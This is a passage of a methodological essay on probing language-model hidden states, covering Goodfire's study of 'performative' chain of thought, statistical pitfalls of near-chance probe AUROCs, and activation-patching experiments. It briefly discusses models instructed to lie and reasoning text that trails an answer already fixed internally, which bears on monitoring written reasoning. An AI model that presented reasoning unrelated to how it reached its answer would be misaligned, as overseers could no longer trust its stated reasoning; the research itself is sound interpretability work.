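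These rates are weaker evidence of hidden information than the secret words are. For Llama, 85.5% of the positions with such a paragraph came from conversations in which the system prompt told the model to lie. A verbalizer could have picked up that instruction from the hidden state, but a person reading the whole conversation would have seen it too.

### Answers that appear before the reasoning does

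When a model writes out its reasoning, the relevant output is all the text so far. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* tests whether hidden states reveal a model's eventual answer before this text does. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, two large open models that write long chains of thought, and smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test that often requires only recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test.

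At various points in the reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

- A probe read the hidden states at all positions up to that point.
- A short inserted prompt forced the model to answer immediately.
- A separate language model read the reasoning so far and inferred which answer it was heading toward.

The target is the model's final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Goodfire calls reasoning "performative" to the extent that the probe or the forced answer predicts the final answer better than the reader of the text does.

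On easier questions, the probes and forced answers were often well above chance from the start, while the separate model caught up only later. On difficult questions, all three started with low accuracy and improved at similar rates. Smaller models also had to write more of their reasoning before their answers became predictable. The gap between the separate model and the other two methods therefore depended on how hard the question was for the model being tested.

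#### What the probe needed

The best probes predicted the final answer on MMLU with 88% accuracy, averaged over every point in the reasoning. This average includes late points where the text may already reveal the answer, so it does not measure the probes' accuracy at the beginning.

The probes were also more complex than the linear probes in most of the earlier comparisons, because they used attention to combine states from many positions. Linear probes on the state at a single position never exceeded 32% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing. If Goodfire had used only those probes, it would have found almost no sign of the answer in the hidden states.

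The better probes were accurate enough to stop the model's reasoning early. When Goodfire stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as a probe's confidence reached 95% and used the probe's prediction as the answer, the model wrote 68% fewer tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of its original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it wrote 33% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Much of the text on easy questions therefore came after a probe could predict the final answer.

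Phrases such as "Wait" and "Aha" appeared about twice as often in responses where the probe's confidence was low as in those where it was high. A reader could therefore use them to judge the model's overall uncertainty, but not to find where its answer changed, because they did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction.

#### Which reader misses the answer

Forced answering does not require a probe or access to hidden states. Anyone who can insert text and run the model can find out early what it would answer. The model's behavior under a different prompt therefore reveals information that is missing from its written reasoning.

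The result also depends on how the separate model uses the text. Its task was to infer the answer from the reasoning. A capable model that also had the question could answer it directly, and on easy questions would usually choose the same option as DeepSeek-R1. It might then predict the final answer well before the reasoning pointed to it, which would reduce the measured gap on easy questions, where the gap was largest.

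Goodfire's comparison therefore shows only that a probe on the hidden states can predict the answer earlier than one method of reading the reasoning can. A predictor trained on the question and the reasoning so far might do as well as the probe, as DeBERTa did in the test on looped language models.

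## Why probe results at or near chance are hard to interpret

Goodfire's linear probes did little better than random guessing, while a more complex probe on the same model predicted its answers well. A researcher who had tried only the linear probes might have reasoned that the probe is at chance, so the information is absent. This inference needs several premises:

- The test set is large enough to distinguish a weak signal from none.
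- The training set is large enough for the probe to find the signal.
- The type of probe can express the relation between state and target.
- The state comes from a layer and position where the information is readable.
- The target is already settled at that position, and its labels are right.
- The researcher knows what score a useless probe would get.

Vera's probes predict from the pre-collapse state whether a model will solve a problem. Many of them scored close to 0.5, which makes them a good test case.

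### Sampling error

Even a useless probe rarely scores exactly 0.5 on a finite test set. If the set contains *n*₁ right and *n*₂ wrong answers, and the probe's scores have no relation to them, the standard error of the AUROC is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_2+1}{12\,n_1 n_2}}$$

| Right and wrong answers in the test set | Standard error | Range containing 95% of useless probes |
|---|---|---|
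| 2 and 38 | 0.21 | 0.08 to 0.92 |
| 4 and 36 | 0.15 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| 20 and 20 | 0.09 | 0.32 to 0.68 |
| 130 and 130 | 0.04 | 0.43 to 0.57 |

The size of the rarer class limits the precision. Adding 160 wrong answers to the first test set in the table would lower its standard error only from 0.212 to 0.206.

In the first version of Vera's study, Mistral solved 11 of 200 problems (5.5%) when asked for a direct answer. A test set with 20% of the problems would contain about two of those successes, and a useless probe would then have about a 9% chance of scoring an AUROC above 0.8. The study reported an AUROC of 0.56, with an interval from 0.39 to 0.75. That interval is too narrow for two successes, but it is consistent with a score over all 200 problems. Cross-validation can produce such a score by repeatedly training on part of the data and scoring the rest, until every problem has one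 held-out score. Even so, the interval includes both the 0.5 expected of a useless probe and the 0.75 of a fairly good one.

The revised version reports an AUROC of 0.74 for Mistral's direct answers on AQUA-RAT, but gives no confidence interval. Of those answers, 6.5% were correct. AUROC is undefined for a bootstrap sample with no correct answers, and if two of 40 test answers are correct, about 13% of bootstrap samples will contain none.

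The same formula gives the sample size a study needs. Detecting a true AUROC of 0.60 with 80% power (in four out of five repetitions of the study) takes roughly 260 test problems if the model answers half of them correctly. An AUROC of 0.70 takes about 65 problems and one of 0.55 takes more than 1,000, because halving the distance from 0.5 quadruples the number needed. If the model answers only 10% correctly, detecting 0.60 takes about 725.

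To use these figures, a researcher must know how strong a signal to expect. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, propose estimating the sample size from a small pilot study instead. Their method is for comparing two probing configurations, and they report that the estimated sample sizes gave enough statistical power in several case studies.

### Accuracy when successes are rare

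In the first version, the probe on Mistral's direct answers was 93.5% accurate. Since 94.5% of the answers were wrong, always predicting "wrong" would have been slightly more accurate. Vera recognized this and also reported the balanced accuracy, which was 0.50. Any probe that makes the same prediction every time gets that score.

A probe can predict the majority class every time even if it has found a signal. Wrong answers outnumbered right ones by 17 to 1, so the evidence in a state would have to favor "right" by more than 17 to 1 before the predicted probability of "right" passed one half. Suppose a probe gave every right answer a 0.2 probability of being right and every wrong answer 0.05. At a threshold of one half, it would predict "wrong" every time and have a balanced accuracy of 0.50, but its AUROC would be 1. A balanced accuracy of 0.50 at a fixed threshold is therefore weak evidence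 that the states contain no signal.

Accuracy can also make a signal look stronger than it is. For chain of thought, the first version interprets the difference between the probe's accuracy of 66% and Mistral's own accuracy of 53% as information lost in the output. As with Qwen's results on ARC-Challenge, this difference does not measure a loss, because the probe predicts whether Mistral will succeed and does not solve the problems itself. The probe's accuracy of 66% and balanced accuracy of 57% also cannot describe the same predictions, because the two measures can differ by at most three percentage points when 53% of answers are right.

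### Fitting noise

Vera's appendix has a robustness table with training, test and shuffled-label AUROCs for all nine combinations of model and benchmark, both with direct answers and with chain of thought. Training AUROCs range from 0.95 to 1.00, while test AUROCs range from 0.46 to 0.86.

A near-perfect training score is unsurprising because each state had tens of thousands of coordinates and there were only about a hundred training problems. A linear probe with more coordinates than examples can fit any labels, even random ones, as long as no state is a weighted sum of the others. The training score therefore doesn't show whether the states contain a signal. The gap between training and test scores doesn't prove that a probe is useless, either. For Mistral's direct answers on ARC-Challenge, the probe scored 1.00 in training and 0.86 on the test problems.

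Overfitting can, however, hide a strong signal. Consider a simple probe that subtracts the average state for wrong answers from the average state for right ones, then scores each new state by its dot product with this difference. Suppose the states have *d* coordinates with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the true averages differ by δ along one direction. With *n* training examples, half of them right answers, the probe's test score is about

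$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{2\,(\delta^2 + 4d/n)}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term 4*d*/*n* comes from errors in the two averages, which add up over all the coordinates.

If δ is 2, a probe using the right direction would have an AUROC of 0.92. With 20,000 coordinates, a trained probe reaches about 0.54 from 120 examples, 0.63 from 1,200 and 0.81 from 12,000. Distinguishing 0.54 from 0.5 would take about 1,600 test problems. These numbers are only illustrative, because real hidden states have less uniform noise and Vera used logistic regression, but they show how a study of 200 problems could miss a signal that separates right from wrong answers very well.

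### Two tables that disagree

The table below compares the AUROCs in the robustness table with those in the paper's main table. Asterisks mark intervals that exclude 0.5.

| Benchmark | Model | Direct answers, robustness table | Chain of thought, robustness table | Chain of thought, main table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73* | 0.50 | 0.56 |
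| GSM8K | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.75* | 0.60 | 0.65* |
| AQUA-RAT | Mistral 7B | 0.74 (no interval) | 0.75* | 0.54 |
| AQUA-RAT | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.61* |
| AQUA-RAT | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| ARC-Challenge | Mistral 7B | 0.86* | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.82* | 0.71* | 0.69* |

With chain of thought, only Qwen's result on ARC-Challenge is distinguishable from chance in both tables. On AQUA-RAT, the main table shows a signal for Llama but not for Mistral, while the robustness table shows the reverse.

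The two tables are probably based on different numbers of problems. For Mistral on GSM8K with chain of thought, the interval is 0.15 wide in the main table and 0.31 wide in the robustness table. Using the standard error formula, the interval for a probe at chance would be about 0.16 wide with all 200 problems, 0.29 with 60 and 0.36 with 40. The main table may therefore pool cross-validated scores for every problem, while the robustness table may use one test set, perhaps of about 60 problems instead of the 40 that Vera describes.

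Sampling error could then account for much of the disagreement. Llama's two scores on AQUA-RAT, 0.46 and 0.61, differ by about one and a half standard errors. Neither score is precise enough to show whether Llama's states contain the signal.

The shuffled-label scores range from 0.49 to 0.60. They vary less than single runs on such a small test set would, so each is probably an average over several shuffles. Fifteen of the 18 scores are above 0.5, and their mean is 0.53, so the procedure may be biased slightly upward. If so, a score of 0.53 with the real labels would be no better than chance.

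### Information that a linear probe cannot read

Even with unlimited data, a linear probe can score exactly 0.5 on information that is fully present in the hidden state. In the earlier example, the state has two random coordinates, *a* and *b*, each +1 or −1. If the model answers correctly only when they differ, a relation called exclusive-or, a linear probe predicts correctness no better than chance, even though *a* and *b* together determine it.

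A linear probe scores each state by *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*. The two kinds of state with right answers score *s* and −*s*, where *s* = *w*₁ − *w*₂, and the two kinds with wrong answers score *t* and −*t*, where *t* = *w*₁ + *w*₂. If *s* is larger than *t* in absolute value, one right-answer score is above both wrong-answer scores and the other is below both. If *t* is larger, both right-answer scores lie between the two wrong-answer scores. In either case, the right answer scores higher in exactly two of the four pairings of a right-answer score with a wrong-answer score. If *s* and *t* are equal in absolute value, counting each tie as half also gives two out of four, so the AUROC is 0.5 for any choice of weights.

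Vera acknowledges that linear probes may underestimate the information in a state. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, likewise say that a low linear-probe score can mean either that the model did not capture the information or that the information is not linearly accessible. A stronger probe can help distinguish these cases, but if a neural-network probe trained on 120 examples also scores 0.5, the information may be missing, or 120 examples may be too few to train the probe to detect it.

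### Layer and position

Information may be readable in one layer and not in another. When Sun and colleagues gave Gemma addition problems, its hidden states at the equals sign formed clear clusters by first digit in layer 25 but not in layer 15. Preprocessing can also remove information. Holmström and colleagues' probes identified the language almost perfectly from the hidden states, but fell to chance when given only the states' main principal components.

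*Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) shows how often a probe can fail on models that have relevant knowledge. Li and Kim tested 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. All of them gave grammatical sentences a higher probability than nearly identical ungrammatical ones more often than chance would predict. Li and Kim then trained a probe on sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, using the difference between the average hidden states for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They tested the probe on 67 datasets, each covering one kind of grammatical contrast.

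The probe succeeded on 94.0% of the datasets for Qwen3-14B but only 13.4% for the smallest Pythia model. Failures on the other datasets do not show that this Pythia model lacks the distinctions, because Li and Kim deliberately used a simple probe on only the last token of each sentence at the final layer, without tuning the choice of layer. Above-chance behavior across all the datasets also does not mean that the model can handle every contrast on which the probe failed.

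They also compared the probe's scores for the two sentences in each pair, so the result did not depend on a fixed threshold. In the small models, the probe still did up to 13.4 percentage points worse than comparing the model's own sentence probabilities. The probabilities have an advantage because they draw on the states at every token, while the probe receives only one state. In the larger models, the probe was sometimes better, by up to 6.9 points.

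For 40 of the datasets, Li and Kim could also test the position where a sentence becomes ungrammatical, such as "likes" in "These dogs likes to jump". Probes succeeded more often at the final punctuation mark, but the successful ones were more accurate at the earlier position. A researcher who tested only one position could therefore underestimate how strong or widespread a signal is.

### Targets that are not yet settled

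A probe may also fail because the target depends on computation that the model has not yet done. In Vera's robustness table, the AUROC is lower with chain of thought than with direct answers in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, and the average falls from 0.69 to 0.57. The first version of the study had found the opposite for Mistral on GSM8K. Unfinished computation could explain the lower AUROC, because with chain of thought the pre-collapse state comes long before the answer, and a mistake in any reasoning step can change the outcome.

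The pattern is only weak evidence. If each AUROC were equally likely to rise or fall, at least seven of nine would move in the same direction about 18% of the time. Changes in class balance, formatting failures and sampling error could also contribute. Mistral's AUROC drop on ARC-Challenge, from 0.86 to 0.48, is harder to dismiss because it is about four standard errors and the model's accuracy hardly changed.

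A lower score from a linear probe does not necessarily mean that the hidden state has less information about the outcome. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, a linear probe lost much of its accuracy while a small neural network still predicted success well. To test directly whether success depends on later computation, one could train probes at several points in the written reasoning and see when the AUROC rises.

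Sampling limits the AUROC even for a perfect predictor. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each easy question and a 20% chance of solving each hard one, with equal numbers of both. A probe that knows these probabilities exactly has an AUROC of

$$0.8\times0.8+\tfrac12\,(0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.8)=0.80$$

If the model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, the best possible AUROC is 0.5, because only random sampling separates the right answers from the wrong ones. Vera used greedy decoding, so this limit does not strictly apply there. But a greedy answer can depend on a near-tie between two tokens late in the reasoning, and the outcome of that near-tie would be very hard to predict from the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

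#### Wrong labels

The labels also have to match the intended target. If a fraction α of the answers labeled right are wrong and a fraction β of those labeled wrong are right, and these errors have nothing to do with the probe's scores, the measured AUROC *A*′ relates to the true one, *A*, by

$$A' = 0.5 + (1-\alpha-\beta)(A-0.5)$$

If, as in the earlier example, Qwen's reasoning on ARC-Challenge led to the right option 81% of the time and formatting failures alone reduced its measured accuracy to 52%, about 60% of the answers labeled wrong would have been right. A probe that predicted whether the reasoning reached the right option with an AUROC of 0.80 would have scored only 0.62 against these labels.

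### Choosing a chance level

The right baseline depends on what the researcher wants to rule out. Shuffling the labels removes any relation between the hidden states and the target, so a score above this baseline shows that some relation exists, but not whether the model's training contributed to it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing a trained model with copies that have random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study by Bennett and colleagues, who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond. In the paper's version, a probe on a BERT model with random weights predicted with better-than-chance accuracy whether film reviews were positive or negative.

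A probe can predict a review's sentiment from a random network's states because those states still depend on the words in the review. If "terrible" shifts the average state in a consistent direction, the probe can associate that direction with negative reviews, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

#### A test against random models

To turn this into a test, the researcher trains the same kind of probe on *B* randomized models and counts how many do at least as well as the probe on the real model. With *T* for the score, the *p*-value is

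$$\hat p = \frac{1+\#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{real}}\}}{B+1}$$

Twenty randomized models are enough for a *p*-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test with 100 randomized models. On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomized networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information, because much of it is already readable in the token embeddings and remains readable after passing through random layers.

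A third experiment used Pythia 160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and about 38% after passing through layers with random weights. The trained layers explained slightly more than the embeddings, and by the end of the network their advantage over the random layers was clear. Even the embeddings would seem to encode world geography if they were compared only with random guessing. Comparing the trained layers with random ones isolates the small part that training adds to them.

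A probe can score no better than the random-model baseline because the experiment has low statistical power. In the sentiment experiment, the trained model's advantage over the random one grew in later layers but did not reach significance, so more reviews might have revealed a difference.

#### When useless probes do not score 0.5

Chance can differ from the obvious value even without a random network. Ye and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B sequences of brackets and trained a probe to predict how many brackets were open, from 0 to 10, after each step of the written reasoning. The probe was 82.0% accurate, although Gemma got none of the final answers right. The baseline should be higher than the 9% expected from guessing evenly among the eleven values, because each bracket changes the count by one, so the count is even after an even number of brackets and odd after an odd number. The fair baseline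 is a probe given only the step number, which could rule out about half of the values if each step covers one bracket.

Cross-validation can also push the baseline below 0.5. Suppose a researcher leaves out one problem at a time, and the probe doesn't use the hidden states but always predicts the share of right answers in its training data. Leaving out a right answer lowers that share slightly and leaving out a wrong one raises it, so every right answer scores lower than every wrong one, and the pooled AUROC is 0. Keeping the same share of right answers in each part of the data avoids this.

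Subtracting a baseline also makes a weak probe result ambiguous, because the hidden state may lack the information or the baseline may already capture it. In the Pythia models, for example, controlling for confidence left almost no signal.

### Testing many probes

A researcher who trains a probe on every layer and reports only the best one can mistake chance for a real result. If 32 useless probes are tested independently at a 5% significance level, there is an 81% chance of at least one false positive. With 20 right and 20 wrong test answers, the highest AUROC among them would average about 0.69. Neighboring layers have similar states, so the real inflation is smaller, but the best layer still looks better than it is.

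*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates the problem by correlating many principal components of the random BERT's states with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences. Some correlations were significant at the usual 5% level, but the paper notes that they would not be expected to survive correction for multiple comparisons.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Vera's main table has nine AUROCs, so each would need a *p*-value below 0.0056, which means it would have to differ from 0.5 by about 2.8 standard errors. If the table scores all 200 problems, Qwen's results on ARC-Challenge and GSM8K are 4.6 and 3.6 standard errors above 0.5 and pass. Llama's result on AQUA-RAT is only 1.9 standard errors above 0.5 and fails. The same result fell below 0.5 in the robustness table.

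When a researcher reports the best probe score from many layers, a shuffled-label test can account for the choice of layer. The researcher shuffles the labels, retrains a probe on every layer, records the highest score, and repeats this many times. The best score with the real labels then has to be unusually high compared with these shuffled-label scores. Because this test takes the similarity between layers into account, it avoids an overly strict correction for multiple comparisons.

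For each dataset, Li and Kim trained 100 probes on different random samples of sentences and compared them with probes trained on shuffled labels. They counted a probe as successful only if its average accuracy was at least 5% higher than that of the shuffled-label probes and the difference was significant after correction for multiple tests.

The 5% threshold is based on a position where there was nothing to find. In "These dogs likes to jump", the sentence is still grammatical at "dogs", so a probe there should fail. The difference between real and shuffled probes there ranged from −2.62% to 1.65%. This minimum effect size matters because 100 runs can make even a tiny difference statistically significant, and runs that draw on the same sentences are not fully independent.

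### Scores slightly above 0.5

An AUROC of 0.56, like those of Mistral and Llama on GSM8K in Vera's main table, could be noise, a confound or a weak signal. On 200 problems, its confidence interval includes 0.5. With 2,000 balanced problems, the interval would run from about 0.53 to 0.59, which would make noise an unlikely explanation.

A larger sample would not rule out a confound such as question length. The surface-feature baselines described earlier can test for confounds, but they also need enough problems. On a small test set, a probe that scores 0.56 can't be reliably ranked above a length baseline that scores 0.53.

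A real signal can be useful even if its AUROC is near 0.5. Suppose that 10% of a model's errors come from misreading a number, and a probe scores those errors lower than every right answer but cannot distinguish the other errors from right answers. Its AUROC is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55, even though it perfectly separates one kind of error from right answers. Looking at the lowest-scoring answers could reveal this when the overall AUROC does not.

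### Making a null result informative

Finding no signal is informative if the experiment would probably have detected one that was present. The researcher can test this by planting a signal. One method is to assign random labels to the problems and choose a random direction in the state. The researcher adds a small step along this direction to the states with one label, subtracts it from the others, and reruns the whole experiment, including normalization and the choice of layer and regularization. Repeating this with different step sizes shows how strong a signal must be for the probe to detect it reliably.

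In the earlier example with 20,000 coordinates and 120 training problems, this check would show that the experiment can miss a signal that would allow an AUROC of 0.92. A planted linear signal tests only the detection of linear signals, so to test a nonlinear probe, the researcher could plant an exclusive-or of two directions. The researcher could also probe for a real property that the state is known to contain, such as whether a prompt exceeds a certain length, with the same number of examples and the same class balance as the target of interest, although such a property may be easier to detect than the target.

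Researchers can use a learning curve to check whether the probe had enough training data. They train it on, for example, 100, 200, 400 and 800 problems and test it on the same held-out set each time. If the curve is still rising at the largest size, the probe needed more data. A flat curve near 0.5 is better evidence that the probe had enough, though a curve can stay flat over a small range and rise later. In the example with 20,000 coordinates, the first tenfold increase in training data raises the AUROC by 0.09, and the next raises it by 0.18.

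The researcher should also try several layers and positions and at least one nonlinear probe, in case the first probe was too simple or in the wrong place. Running more tests makes it more likely that one will succeed by chance, so any combination that succeeds needs to be confirmed on new problems.

#### Setting a limit in advance

A very small study would almost always produce no significant difference from an AUROC of 0.5, so that finding alone does not establish a null result. The researcher also has to choose, before the experiment, the smallest AUROC that would matter, and then show that the true value is probably lower. This is called an equivalence test. If the limit is 0.60, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval has to be below 0.60. A probe with a true AUROC of 0.5 needs about 210 balanced test problems to have an 80% chance of meeting this condition. A score of 0.50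 on 40 balanced problems can rule out only values above about 0.65.

Mistral's result on ARC-Challenge with chain of thought, in Vera's main table, comes close to this standard. The AUROC is 0.52, with an interval from 0.43 to 0.60. Vera set no limit in advance, but the interval makes it unlikely that this linear probe, with this amount of training data, has a true AUROC much above 0.60. The interval doesn't limit the AUROC of a probe with more training data or a different form.

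#### What these checks cannot exclude

Even a study that passes all of these checks cannot show that a hidden state lacks the information in the strict sense. This is because the last-position state almost always identifies the prompt, and under greedy decoding the prompt determines the model's answer. A null result can only put an upper limit on how much information the tested kinds of probe can extract.

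The model may use the information in a form that none of the probes can read. Its later layers can also combine the probed state with keys and values from other positions, which a probe on a single state does not receive. A near-chance result also applies only to prompts like those in the test set. Hidden states might contain no detectable sign of an error on school mathematics problems but a clear one when the prompt asks about an obscure person.

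## Testing whether the model can use the information

A probe is a separate predictor, so its success shows only that someone with labeled examples can find the target in a hidden state. The model's later layers may not use it. Early in training, for example, a probe could predict from Pythia-6.9B's hidden states whether a subject was singular or plural, while the model's choice between "is" and "are" was still no better than chance. A model can also use information that a probe misses. Gemma turned its vector at the equals sign into a digit, although a probe that fitted the digit as a linear function of that vector did badly.

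Researchers test whether a model can use the information in a hidden state by copying that state from one run into another, or by feeding it back into the model in place of a token.

### Activation patching, step by step

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, copied single hidden states from a chain of thought into a run in which the model had to answer directly. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. Each patch works as follows:

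1. The model solves a problem with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. The researchers save the hidden states of every token it writes.
2. The same model receives the same problem with an instruction to give only the final number.
3. When this second run reaches layer *l* at the last prompt position, the researchers overwrite its state with the saved layer-*l* state of one reasoning token.
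4. The layers above *l* continue from the new vector, and the model generates text as usual.
5. A program compares the last number in the output with the right answer.

The researchers repeated this for every reasoning token, in every second layer and the last one. They used greedy decoding and changed nothing else, so any difference in the answer came from the copied vector. But the model could still attend to the problem in its prompt, so a vector could help without containing the answer.

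Without a patch, Llama answered 8.7% of the problems correctly when asked directly and 84.6% with chain of thought. Qwen's figures were 19.8% and 89.2%. At least one patch led to the right answer for 99.5% of the problems in Llama and 99.7% in Qwen. Llama's chain of thought had failed on 211 problems, and each of these except six had at least one patch that led to the right answer.

### Could the right answers be luck?

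These percentages count a problem as recovered if any patch works, and there were many patches. Llama's reasoning on GSM8K averages about 170 tokens, so 16 layers give roughly 2,750 attempts per problem. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of producing the right number, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1-(1-0.002)^{2750}\approx 0.996$$

The 99.5% figure could therefore arise even if only a tiny fraction of patches succeeded. In fact, about 26% of Llama's patches did. On the problems where its reasoning had failed, the median success rate was still 8.1%, or more than 200 successful patches for a typical problem. These are too many to be isolated flukes, but almost any disturbance to the model could still have produced them.

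To test this, Mehrafarin and colleagues took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 of Llama's problems and replaced each copied state with a random vector of the same length. Only 20.7% of these patches still produced the right answer. They conclude that roughly a fifth of the effect comes from disturbing the model and the rest from the content of the states.

This comparison exaggerates the role of content because it includes only patches that already succeeded. If real and random vectors both succeeded 26% of the time on every problem, the real vectors would still score 100% here and the random ones 26%. The random vectors actually scored 20.7%, which is somewhat lower and suggests that content matters, but much less than a comparison with 100% implies. A fair control would try random vectors at all positions and layers, including those where the original patch failed, and count how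 many problems they recover.

A patched run that writes out new reasoning can also succeed by luck, because it gives the model another try. A model that solves 85% of problems will probably solve some of the others if it tries again. To rule this out, one could sample a few thousand ordinary chains of thought for each failed problem and count how often at least one is right. Without this comparison, a successful patch shows that the model can solve the problem, but not that it had already found the solution in its failed attempt.

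### What the patches transferred

The text Llama wrote after a patch helps show what the copied states contained. The table shows patches from the first and last quarters of the original reasoning separately, and its last column covers patches from all four quarters.

| Output after the patch | Share, first quarter (%) | Share, last quarter (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full written reasoning | 21.9 | 9.8 | 62.5 |
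| Mostly equations | 19.5 | 15.3 | 51.8 |
| One short step | 8.6 | 5.9 | 36.6 |
| Final answer only | 32.9 | 48.6 | 10.8 |
| No answer or noise | 17.1 | 20.5 | 0 to 3.0 |

When the patched model gave only a final answer, it was right 10.8% of the time, barely more often than without a patch (8.7%). Even with states from the last quarter of the reasoning, when the chain had often reached its result, it was right only 15.3% of the time. Most of the benefit therefore came from patches that made the model write out a solution despite the instruction not to.

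States from verbs also worked better than states from the results of calculations (41.8% against 19.2%), the opposite of what one would expect if the patches mainly transferred finished calculations. In one example, Llama made an arithmetic mistake while reasoning about jellyfish. Copying the layer-1 state of the token "jelly" made the model write the correct equation and its result, 72,000. The model has done little computation by layer 1, so this patch more likely prompted a new attempt than transferred a solution.

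Mehrafarin and colleagues also searched for a single combination of layer and relative token position that worked across problems. When the model had enough room to write, the best combination recovered 71% or 80% of the problems, depending on the length limit. Its position was in the first quarter of the reasoning. Luck over thousands of attempts cannot explain this result, because the same combination was used for every problem. But 80% is close to Llama's normal accuracy with chain of thought, so the copied state may only have switched the model into step-by-step reasoning.

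The source of the state also affected how good the new reasoning was, so a simple switch is not the whole explanation. Full written reasoning was correct less often when it came from number patches than when it came from verb patches. Successful patches were also denser when the original chain was correct than when it was wrong, in 82% of pairwise comparisons. This is weaker evidence, since easier problems would produce both more correct chains and more successful patches.

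### Directions built from successful patches

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* extends the experiment to 9,120 questions from 25 tasks. The tasks are GSM8K, StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions), and 23 difficult reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The researchers patched every reasoning token in three late layers of the same two models and labeled each state "recovering" if it led to the right answer and "failed" otherwise.

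For each question, they averaged the recovering states into a vector *c*⁺ and the failed ones into *c*⁻. They then turned the last state of the direct prompt, *z*, to point along a mixture of the two while keeping its length:

$$d = c^+ - 0.5\,c^-, \qquad z \leftarrow \lVert z\rVert\,\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

They did this once, in one layer, before the model wrote anything. The table gives average accuracy over the 25 tasks and the average number of tokens written.

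| Last state of the direct prompt | Llama accuracy (%) | Qwen accuracy (%) | Tokens, Llama / Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 46 | 52 | 1 / 1 |
| Turned toward *c*⁺ | 80 | 82 | 17 / 18 |
| Turned toward *d* | 85 | 86 | 19 / 19 |
| Turned toward *c*⁻ | 9 | 16 | 4 / 6 |
| Turned toward the task's average *d* | 46 | 50 | 8 / 15 |
| Chain of thought, for comparison | 69 | 77 | 197 / 245 |

With each question's own direction, Llama did at least as well as with chain of thought on nearly every task. Qwen did worse than with chain of thought on six tasks, including GSM8K (83% against 90%). The directions also produced the right answer on 64% of the questions that Llama had got wrong with both prompts, and on 70% of the questions that Qwen had got wrong with both.

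The method requires the correct answer in advance, because the researchers use it to decide which states count as recovering. On a multiple-choice question, some patches make the model answer A and others B. If B is right, the researchers average the states that led to B, and the resulting direction may carry little more than an instruction to answer B. This concern is serious because 22 of the 25 tasks are multiple-choice or have only two possible answers.

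The comparison with chain of thought is also uneven, because chain of thought gets one attempt per question, whereas a direction summarizes about 200 attempts that the researchers have already marked.

On Causal Judgement, a yes-or-no task, a linear probe predicted which of Qwen's states would recover the answer with an AUROC of only 0.52, yet the directions raised accuracy from 56% to 86%. This could mean that the model can use information that the probe cannot read, but the answer key could also explain both figures. If each state pushes the model toward "yes" or "no" regardless of the question, a "yes" state succeeds on some questions and fails on others, so a probe given only the state cannot predict the outcome. Within a single question, however, the answer key is enough to identify the states that push toward the correct answer.

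A useful control would be to pick a wrong option for each question, build a direction from the states that led to it, and measure how often the model then chose that option. If the model chose it about 85% of the time, the directions would show that hidden states can steer the answer, but not that they contain the right one.

The three tasks with numerical answers are more persuasive because a patch is less likely to produce the right number by chance. On GSM8K, the directions raised Llama's accuracy from 9% to 86%, and the model wrote an average of 39 tokens, often including short calculations.

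Attempts to remove the need for an answer key mostly failed. A direction averaged over a whole task gave no gain overall, even on the questions used to compute the average. It helped by more than ten points only on GSM8K and another arithmetic task, where it may have acted as a general signal to write out the steps. A regressor trained to predict each direction from the direct prompt alone also gave no gain. On most tasks, the directions therefore work because of something specific to each question, which could be either the model's reasoning or information from the answer key.

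### Feeding the hidden state back

The second kind of test leaves out the token. Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the top-layer vector itself as the next input, in place of the embedding of a chosen token *y*<sub>t</sub>:

$$\text{ordinary: } x_{t+1}^{0}=E[y_t], \qquad \text{Coconut: } x_{t+1}^{0}=x_t^{L}$$

Here *E* is the embedding matrix and *L* is the top layer. After a fixed number of these steps, called continuous thoughts, the model returns to writing tokens. Training replaces the written reasoning with these vectors one stage at a time. Using vectors is meant to keep several possible next steps open, whereas a token commits the model to one.

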